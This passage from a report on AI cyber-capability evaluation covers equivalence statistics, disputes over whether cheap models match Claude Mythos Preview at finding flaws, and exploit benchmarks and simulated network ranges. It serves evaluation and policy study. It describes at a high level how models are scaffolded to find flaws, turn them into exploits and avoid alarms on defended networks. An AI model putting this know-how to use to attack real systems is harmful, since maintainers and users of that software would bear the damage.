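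| Successes in ten attempts | 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead | Equal within 20 points? | GPT-5.5 no more capable, within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview 3, GPT-5.5 2 | −21 to +39 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Mythos Preview 6, GPT-5.5 3 | −6 to +57 | Inconclusive | Yes |

The last column shows the upper limit on GPT-5.5's possible lead, which is 21 points in the first row and 6 in the second. The newer counts therefore offer some support for the one-sided claim that GPT-5.5 leads by no more than 10 points on this range, even though they make equality look less likely. The support is weak because the interval is only approximate with so few runs and nobody fixed the 10-point margin beforehand.

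Ten runs per model are too few to show that two models are equal within a narrow margin, whatever the results. If both models succeeded 3 times in 10, the confidence interval for the difference in their success rates would run from −31 to +31 percentage points, and even if both succeeded every time, it would run from −21 to +21.

### How many runs equality takes

Suppose both models really succeed at the same rate *p*, and each gets *n* runs. The standard error of the observed difference is then √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference. By chance, the observed difference itself will stray from zero, but 80% of the time it stays within 1.282 standard errors. The margin must leave room for both, so for an 80% chance of passing (80% "power")

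*m* = (1.645 + 1.282) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives *n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.927/*m*)².

At a 30% success rate and a 10-point margin, *n* = 0.42 × (2.927/0.1)², or about 360 runs per model. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. If the claim is only that one model is no more dangerous than the other, just one end of the interval can cause a failure, so 0.842 replaces 1.282.

| Margin | Runs per model to show equality | Runs per model to show "no more capable" |
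|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,440 | 1,040 |
| 10 points | 360 | 260 |
| 20 points | 90 | 65 |

Using a 95% interval would raise the number of runs from 360 to about 440. Testers also have to stick to the number they planned, because if they keep adding runs until the interval fits inside the margin, they will accept false claims more than 5% of the time.

These figures assume that the two models are exactly equal. If the new model's true success rate is 35% and the reference model's is 30%, showing that the new model's rate is no more than 10 points higher takes about 1,080 runs of each model. If the new model's true rate is only 20%, about 60 runs of each are enough. A developer can therefore show this with few runs if its model is clearly weaker, but may be unable to do enough runs if its model is slightly stronger.

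Testing for equality on a cyber range takes a lot of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt on The Last Ones, so 360 attempts with each of two models could use 72 billion.

Counting completed steps instead of completed attacks gives more information per attempt. But ten attempts at a 32-step attack are not 320 independent observations, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 never reaches the other 20. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where a student simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million experiments. Reducing each run to one number, such as the steps completed, and comparing those numbers across runs avoids this mistake.

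For the same reason, testers can learn only so much from one range, however many runs they do. After 360 attempts per model on The Last Ones, they would know a good deal about how the models perform on that network but very little about how they perform on others. To support a claim about corporate networks in general, they would need many different ranges rather than the two AISI had.

### Rare successes when attempts are cheap

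A small difference per attempt can become a large one for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose one model succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts to write a working exploit, and another in 2%. The gap is 1.5 points, well inside a 5-point margin. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39% for the first model, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% for the second.

The gap is now 48 points. An attacker who can copy a program and attack it privately may need to succeed just once, and failed attempts use only computing time.

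Small tests will usually miss such a difference. With ten attempts each, both models would score zero about 78% of the time. Even in 100 attempts, the stronger model has a 13% chance of never succeeding. If both models have a true success rate of 0.5%, it takes about 3,400 attempts per model to show that their rates are within half a percentage point of each other.

The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may be false. A model that succeeds 2% of the time on average might always succeed against one target in 50 and never against the others. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen target would then still have only a 2% chance of producing at least one success. Testers therefore have to make repeated attempts at each target. They can then set the margin on the chance that an attacker with a stated budget succeeds at least once.

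If each failure sets off an alarm, or an attacker gets only one chance, the success rate per attempt is the better measure.

### Equal averages and different solved tasks

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, each solve 60 of 100 tasks. Alder solves 45 of the 50 tasks on web applications and 15 of the 50 on operating systems, and Birch does the reverse. An attacker targeting operating systems would get three times as many successes from Birch as from Alder, despite their equal totals.

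Real models show milder versions of this. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the total scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models differed on which questions they answered correctly. Gringras found that under one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Those two changes average to a gain of one point. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many of the Linux kernel tasks.

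A claim that two models are equal across several domains should pass a separate test in each, because a single average could hide an exception. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) applied one-sided tests in this way to two models that choose between options described in text. With enough additional training data, one model proved no worse than the other in some domains, but no amount that Brom tried was enough on the LIAR2 dataset.

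Requiring every domain to pass makes it harder to establish that two models are equal when they are, though it does not make a false claim of equality more likely. If five domains each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. Raising the chance that all five pass to 80% takes about 560 runs per model in each domain instead of 360, at the same margin and success rate.

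Averages can also hide how consistently a model performs. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* notes that two drug products can have the same average effect but vary by different amounts within the same patient. Similarly, one model might always solve the same half of the tasks, while another solves each task on half of its attempts. Both average 50%, but an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually get the second model to solve every task.

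Paired designs can reduce the number of tests. Generic drug trials commonly give each volunteer both products, one after the other, so differences between people largely cancel out. With AI models, testers can give both models the same tasks and compare them task by task. Only the tasks that exactly one model solves then count towards the difference. If *q* is the share of such tasks, and the models are equally good overall, the number of tasks needed is

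*n* = *q* × (2.927/*m*)².

If two models each solve 30% of tasks, with no tendency to solve the same ones, they disagree on 42% of tasks. Pairing their results then doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed to test for equality within a 10-point margin, which is still 360. If the models disagree on only 14% of tasks, about 120 are enough.

Singh used this approach to calculate how many questions common benchmarks would need for a 2-point margin. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of questions, so Singh calculated that 2,164 questions were needed. The number for GPQA, a harder science test, was 749 because the models disagreed less. But Singh's formula uses 0.842 where a test of equality needs 1.282, so these numbers give about a 60% chance of passing instead of the intended 80%. The corrected numbers are roughly 3,000 questions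 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

Few cyber benchmarks are that large. If two models disagreed on 14% of tasks, ExploitGym's 898 tasks would support a margin of about 3.7 points, and the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic used would support one of about 18.5 points. Models from different developers may well disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, which would require wider margins.

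### Drift from the first reference

Equivalence tests do not prevent the drift described earlier for open-weight releases. Suppose a developer applies a 10-point margin to each new release, and each release is really 6 points better than the one before. If the first model completes a range in 30% of attempts, its fifth successor completes it in 60%. With about 1,700 runs per model, each of the early releases would have roughly an 80% chance of passing a no-more-dangerous test against its predecessor. More runs make the drift easier, because a more precise test can pass a model whose true gain is just below the margin.

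Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for the corresponding problem in drug trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last but still passes a trial against it. A fixed baseline guards against this in AI testing too. In the example, the second release would be 12 points above the first model, so it would very rarely pass an adequately sized test against that model.

For this test, the developer has to keep the exact checkpoint of the original model and rerun it, because an old score reflects old tools and budgets. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones to 6 in 10 with a newer checkpoint under the same name, so a claim that another model is "equal to Mythos Preview" could refer to either version. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better, since the interval for the difference is the same −6 to +57 points as before.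 The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, which the older one had not, and that is stronger evidence of improvement.

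## Recognising a known flaw and finding an unknown one

Even a comparison with thousands of runs can show that two models are equal at the wrong task. In April 2026 a dispute began over whether small, cheap models could already find the flaws that had made Claude Mythos Preview famous. The initial evidence for the small models came from showing them short pieces of code that contained the flaws, whereas Mythos Preview had found the same flaws in whole operating systems.

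Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a software project and a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then worked in parallel, each focusing on a different file and running the software to test for suspected bugs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They yielded a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that let an outsider take full control of some servers.

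### Eight models and one function

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, responded within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models, most of them open-weight, could recover much of the same analysis. For the FreeBSD test, Fort isolated the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which of its inputs came from the network, and asked eight models to assess it for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single call without tools, so it could not run the code or read the rest of the program. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

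The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because it appears only when several conditions coincide. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Fort's prompt for this flaw included a hint about which comparisons in the code to think about. Even with the hint, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Fort graded the other six models' answers between B+ and F. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

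Fort calls this kind of ability "jagged", meaning that a model's rank on one security task is a poor guide to its rank on another. A third test gave over 25 models a short piece of code that seemed vulnerable but was safe. Several small models identified it as safe while many larger ones did not, and GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on the OpenBSD flaw, got it wrong.

Fort wrote in the post that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own, and that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also did not deny that Mythos Preview was highly capable. But he concluded that discovery-grade abilities were "broadly accessible", which goes further than the tests, because he already knew where the flaw was when he ran them.

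Other people omitted the limits when they repeated AISLE's findings. A forum post that quoted AISLE's summary was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, although the quoted passage mentions that AISLE had isolated the relevant code. The investor Tunguz, in *The jagged frontier of AI security*, wrote that a tiny model "spotted the same critical vulnerability" that Anthropic had presented as needing a restricted model to find. Well-known sceptics also cited the post, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, who, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, advises AISLE.

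### A detector that flags everything

A detector that reported an overflow in every function it read would always find the flaw in the FreeBSD function, which is an overflow, but it would be useless. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of which contain an overflow, it would produce 10,000 reports. A reviewer spending 15 minutes on each report would need 2,500 hours to pick out the ten real ones.

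Let *r* be the share of functions that are flawed, *s* the share of flawed functions that a detector reports, and *f* the share of sound functions that it reports by mistake. The share of its reports that are real is then

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Three detectors that each find all ten flaws (*s* = 1) can differ enormously in how much work they leave for the reviewer:

| Share of sound functions reported (*f*) | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Hours of review |
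|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,990 | 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 67% | 6,660 | 0.15% | 1,670 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 27 |

The 67% comes from AISLE's own follow-up. A reader, Chase Brower, had noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability after FreeBSD's developers had fixed the function. Fort called this a fair test and ran models three times on each version of the function, flawed and fixed. Six models completed every run. Together they reported the flaw in all 18 trials on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials on the fixed code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time, so on this pair of functions they did no better than the detector that flags everything. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six trials.

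Models may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on a fixed function, which looks almost the same as the flawed one. Still, a result of eight out of eight is very weak evidence that a model can find flaws until someone also tests it on sound code.

False alarms are less of a problem when software can check the reports. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and they report no false positives among the FFmpeg flaws it checked. If a model can write an input that triggers a suspected flaw, it can use such a tool to filter its own reports. Fort's test did not give the models a chance to do this.

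### Semgrep's wider search

On 17 April Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published an experiment that made the models do more of the searching. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight trials per model at each level of help. At the first level, the models received the whole file that contained the flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and at the second they received only the flawed function.

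The table below shows the number of successful trials out of eight. For FreeBSD, success meant reporting the right flaw as the main finding. For OpenBSD, the model also had to identify at least two of the three conditions that produce the flaw. Where a cell has two numbers, Semgrep's summary and its trial-by-trial results differ.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
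|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 or 4 | 7 |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 8 | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 |

The models succeeded in about 34 of 40 FreeBSD trials when they had only the function to read, which broadly agrees with AISLE's result, but in only 2 of 40 when they had the whole file. The number of OpenBSD successes fell from 27–30 to 1. Most of the models' success therefore depended on someone else having narrowed the search, and even in the whole-file trials, the models did not have to find the right file among the operating system's thousands.

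Semgrep's own summary is harsher than this table. Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", because it counted an answer as fully correct only if it included particular details. It also gave little credit when a model reported the correct finding second. In seven of eight whole-file trials on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 pointed to the right function, but only after reporting something else. Qwen 3.6 Plus did much the same on OpenBSD. An attacker who read the whole answer would still have had the right lead.

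Eight trials are also too few to rule out a low success rate, and a low rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each trial has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD covered many files, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many of those runs covered the file with the 27-year-old flaw.

Neither AISLE nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so AISLE's results cannot show that the small models equal it, and Semgrep's cannot show how far behind it the other models are. Semgrep also did not report any trials on patched code, although it lists an acceptable false-positive rate among the things that matter.

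### AISLE's reply

The best defence of AISLE's position is that narrowing the search does not require a powerful model. Anthropic's own method splits a project into files and assigns each file to a separate copy of the model. A simple program can do the same with a cheap model, and because that model costs a hundredth as much, the program can have it read every file instead of only the promising ones. On this view, Semgrep's whole-file test measured a model without a proper system around it.

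Fort, in *System Over Model*, tested this idea with a tool called nano-analyzer. It runs a cheap model in three stages on each file:

1. The model writes a short security briefing on what the file does and which of its inputs an outsider could control.
2. A second call uses the briefing to look for flaws.
3. Several rounds of sceptical review try to reject each finding, with the ability to search the rest of the code for relevant text.

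The tool cannot run the software it examines. Fort tried it with six models on the full file containing the FreeBSD flaw, testing each model three times on the original file and three times on the fixed one. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 trials on the original and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the fixed file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none in this one. This is good evidence that a better system can remove many of a small model's mistakes.

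Fort then ran the tool on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them, and its security team began investigating a memory error that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All the scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees. The tool found previously unreported bugs while searching a whole codebase, which answers the objection that small models can recognise only what someone has already found.

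The reply does not show whether the tool could find the harder flaw, the one in OpenBSD, because Fort does not report that it did. Fort also acknowledges that the tool would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The $100 cost excludes the time people spent reviewing the findings.

That time can be considerable. The security researcher clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models missed the known flaw on their first run, though repeat tests showed that this was partly bad luck. Gemma 4 31B found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the right file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through 11 of 14 repeat reviews. False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the tool classed as valid, but only one was a real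 defect. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 to five, and it kept the known flaw in all five trials in which clearbluejar supplied it. The experiment supports AISLE's claim about the importance of the system, though clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems.

In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws, though not at writing exploits. The strongest evidence for this is AISLE's public record. Public advisories for one FreeBSD release cycle credit AISLE and Anthropic with three vulnerabilities each. Those for an April release of OpenSSL credit AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE (2026) adds that it found 6 of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in the June release of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet.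 Project maintainers accepted these flaws as real, so the record does not depend on AISLE's own grading.

But the record compares two organisations' work, and the models are only part of that work. Fort does not know how thoroughly Anthropic searched OpenSSL, and both companies may have undisclosed findings. AISLE also has specialist staff and a system developed over more than a year. It has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so not all of its discoveries are evidence about small open-weight models. They do show that a skilled team did not need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws in heavily tested software. A claim that someone without such a team could do equally well with a cheap model needs further evidence.

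### Counts from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing offers evidence from real software on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found totals 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

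Suppose a company normally spends $10,000 a month searching for flaws with a model and finds ten serious ones. If it spends $36,000 on the same model and finds 36, its count rises by 260% although the model has not improved. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of a better model, researchers would need to know what each organisation spent and what an older model would have found for the same money. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Epoch AI is more confident about exploit development, which has harder benchmarks.

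Mozilla's tests on Firefox come closer to a direct comparison. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 uncovered 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla then fixed. Its earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth of that number. The two models searched nearly the same code, and Opus 4.6 went first, when more easy flaws should have been left. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but Anthropic does not give the budget or the amount of human effort for either search.

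Anthropic's figures also suggest that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real. That is far higher than clearbluejar's one in 30, although the two searches covered different code and Anthropic's used a far more expensive system. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Anthropic says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

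The headline totals are weaker evidence about the model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for the whole project by October. A month later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 were labelled "fixed". But those records cover only the open-source software that Anthropic itself reports on. They leave out fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The number of fixes also depends on how much time maintainers have, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

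Anthropic gains commercially if people believe its model is uniquely powerful, while AISLE and Semgrep gain if customers believe the surrounding tools matter more than the model. These incentives are a reason to give more weight to confirmation by software maintainers than to the companies' own summaries.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gave sceptics their best-known example. In May he described a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code that someone else had run with Mythos Preview (Stenberg, 2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, hardly any of them false alarms.

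Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than those tools. But Stenberg noted that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, and that Mythos Preview might do much better on other software.

Later discoveries make it hard to believe a common explanation for the low number, that curl had few flaws left. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code since 2001. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced fixes for 22 more in October. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but the scan clearly missed many flaws.

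The single flaw that Mythos Preview found is only a lower bound on its ability. Stenberg did not know how many tokens the scan had used, and nobody reported repeating it, so a longer or repeated scan might have found flaws that this one missed.

More reports would not necessarily have meant more vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have confirmed somewhat more of the same reports in May. Anyone who counts flaws to compare two models therefore needs the same people to judge both sets of reports by the same standard.

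### A fair test of discovery

A test that could settle the dispute would give Mythos Preview and the cheaper models the same whole codebases, with no hints about which file or function to examine. The codebases should contain flaws that maintainers have confirmed but not yet published, so that no model can have memorised them. For each flaw, the models should also search a version in which the maintainers have fixed it, and reporting the flaw there would count as a false alarm.

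Testers should give each model the same budget rather than the same number of runs, because the main advantage of a cheap model is that people can run it far more often. Fort estimated that GPT-OSS-120b cost about 600 times less per token than Mythos Preview, based on a guess at Mythos Preview's price. Testers should compare the models at several budgets, because a cheap model might find more flaws than an expensive one for $100 but fewer for $20,000.

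The budget should include human review. If reviewers spend the same number of hours on each model's reports, without knowing which model produced them, the score can be the number of real flaws they confirm. In the earlier example, reviewers could confirm nearly all ten flaws in 27 hours using the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, but would probably confirm none in that time using the detector that flags everything.

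The test would also need many more flaws than the two in the April dispute. By the earlier calculation, a 10-point margin could require about 360 flaws.

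## Testing whole attacks, and why easier tests hid a gap

Finding a flaw is only the first stage of an attack. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. That spring, tests of the later stages had suggested that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. The two models got similar scores on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, and each completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in a few of its ten attempts.

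### Why the tie did not last

Epoch AI has two explanations for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were close to saturation.

The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners in April was much stronger, so the similarity did not hold for the model people were using. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested did better on The Last Ones and also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it in ten attempts. The difference between three successes and none is not statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.21), but it is in the same direction as the other results.

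A model's score can also change between reports. The AI Security Institute first reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on its expert-level tasks, but the later comparison with GPT-5.5 used 68.6%. That 4.4-point change is larger than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both saturated AISI's suite of short, self-contained cyber tasks. Six of the tasks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The suite had no harder tasks, so it could not show which model could solve more difficult ones.

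AISI keeps the token limit because, without it, models succeed too often for the tests to measure how long a task they can handle. A tight limit spreads the scores out again, but the scores then compare what the models can do with few tokens. The most capable recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so a low limit can hide the difference that a parity claim has to rule out.

A benchmark can also be saturated at a score below 100%. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws by making the software crash. The best system scored about 20% when the benchmark came out, and a year later Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so two models that both score 95% may have no solvable tasks left.

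### Epoch AI's cyber index

To compare models across many tests, Epoch AI built a cyber version of its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The general index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *k* for how sharply scores rise with ability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

The index uses the values that best fit all the published scores at once. The models don't all have to have taken the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough.

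Suppose Alder has an ability of 5 and Birch an ability of 4, and *k* is 1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, Alder scores 99.3% and Birch 98.2%, which most people would call a tie. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4.5, Alder scores 62% and Birch 38%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but it is obvious only on the harder benchmark.

Impossible tasks distort this calculation, so Epoch AI rescales some scores. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws can lead to a full exploit. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 tasks, as the maximum. This raises Mythos Preview's score (157 successes) from 17.5% to 26.9% and GPT-5.5's (120 successes) from 13.4% to 20.6%. The gap grows from 4.1 to 6.3 percentage points although no result has changed, so anyone who sets a margin in percentage points should first decide which tasks to include in the denominator.

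On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning that models would have reached its level about 7 months later if progress had continued at its earlier pace. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months).

The overlap between the two intervals is not evidence that the models are equal. Both figures are distances from the same trend line, so an error in the line would move them together and leave the gap between the models about the same. A parity claim needs an interval for that gap, which cannot be calculated from the two separate intervals alone.

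The index also has weaknesses. Much of the jump comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a set of flawed programs that hold cryptocurrency. Scoring rules vary too, since most of the benchmarks average the success of single attempts, but on OpenAI's internal ranges a model gets credit if any of 16 attempts works. And because most of the benchmarks test exploit development, the index gives little evidence about which models are better at finding flaws.

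### Five tests that reach further

Some newer tests cover more of an attack or use harder targets. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into full control of a program. *ExploitGym* (Wang and colleagues) covers more kinds of software, and AISI's two ranges test attacks across a network. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, has built two more tests. *CyScenarioBench* uses private simulations of long operations, and *FrontierCyber* uses real devices and software.

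| Test | What the model is given | What counts as success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in a browser component, with its fix and the source code | Up to 16 verified capabilities, ending with running code of the model's choice | Finding the flaw, other software, reliability outside the test |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Retrieving a secret by running unauthorised code through that flaw | Finding the flaw, and standard defences in the main results |
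| AISI's ranges | Access to a simulated network, and a goal | Completing a long chain of steps | Getting into the network, active defenders |
| CyScenarioBench | An unfamiliar simulated organisation, and a goal | Completing the whole operation | Real systems, many models working together |
| FrontierCyber | A real system, and a goal | Retrieving a hidden value that only a successful attack exposes | A known level of difficulty, a target that stays the same over time |

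None of these tests covers every part of a real attack, and they miss different parts. Two models could score the same on any one of them and differ on the rest.

### From a known flaw to full control

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A sandbox inside V8 limits the damage a flaw can do, and ExploitBench left it and the other normal defences on. Each model had three attempts per flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage at least once. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model.

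| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Gains control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that stopped at the first row would show all three models as equal. Stopping at the second would put them in the right order but greatly understate Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. At the last stage, the 90% interval for that lead runs from about 30 to 57 percentage points, so 41 flaws are enough to reject equality when the test is sufficiently hard.

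The gap does not seem to come from the harness or the budget. Even in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 reached the last stage on only one flaw. Failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, which suggests that more turns would not have helped the weaker models much. An attempt cost an average of $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, so the same money buys four GPT-5.5 attempts, but the extra attempts add little if nearly all of them fail at the same barrier.

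Lee and Brumley also report that Mythos Preview achieved far more with some of the flaws than experienced exploit researchers had expected them to allow. In one case the model succeeded with an approach that Lee and another specialist had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Expert judgement about what a flaw allows is therefore a poor substitute for testing when someone needs an upper bound on a model's ability.

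ExploitBench separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, released a few months later, scored 100%, the most the benchmark can measure. ExploitBench therefore cannot distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

In ExploitGym, the size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model used the flaw it was given, and they had other AI models check this. But the tested models often exploited a different flaw nearby instead. The researchers also reran each model's successful tasks with standard defences switched on.

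| Tasks solved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through any flaw, defences off | 226 | 210 | 1.1 |
| Through the given flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 | 1.3 |
| Through the given flaw, defences on | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |

An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the first row may be the best guide to the danger for old, poorly protected software. The models are nearly level on that row, although some of those successes may come from flaws that appeared in their training data. The last row is more relevant to modern software with its defences on, and there Mythos Preview has more than twice as many successes.

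Even there, GPT-5.5 remained ahead on the Linux kernel, with eight successes to three. In the main comparison, it also solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview did not, while Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not. The time limit may also matter. With six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits at the end. The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 with the longer limit, so we can't tell from this whether the gap would have grown or shrunk.

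### Simulated networks without defenders

A working exploit is only part of an attack on an organisation. In The Last Ones, a model has to work its way through about 20 machines on four connected networks to reach a protected database. Failing one step can end the attempt, even if the model would have done well on the later ones. For example, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. The AI Security Institute therefore did not treat the failure as evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

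Both ranges still lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms, which is their most important limit. A model that reaches the database in 50 actions and one that needs 500 could both get full marks. If each action on a real network had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the first model would go unnoticed about 61% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time.

A tie on the ranges is therefore weak evidence of how two models would compare in attacks on a bank with a round-the-clock security team, where one could do far better than the other. AISI wrote in spring 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but the ranges it used for a comparison published in July still had none.

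CyScenarioBench partly fills this gap. Its designers study real incidents, work out the choices the attackers faced, and build new simulated organisations in which a model faces similar choices. The organisations have monitoring tools that react to what the model does and simulated employees who may fall for deception. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces real defences or real people.

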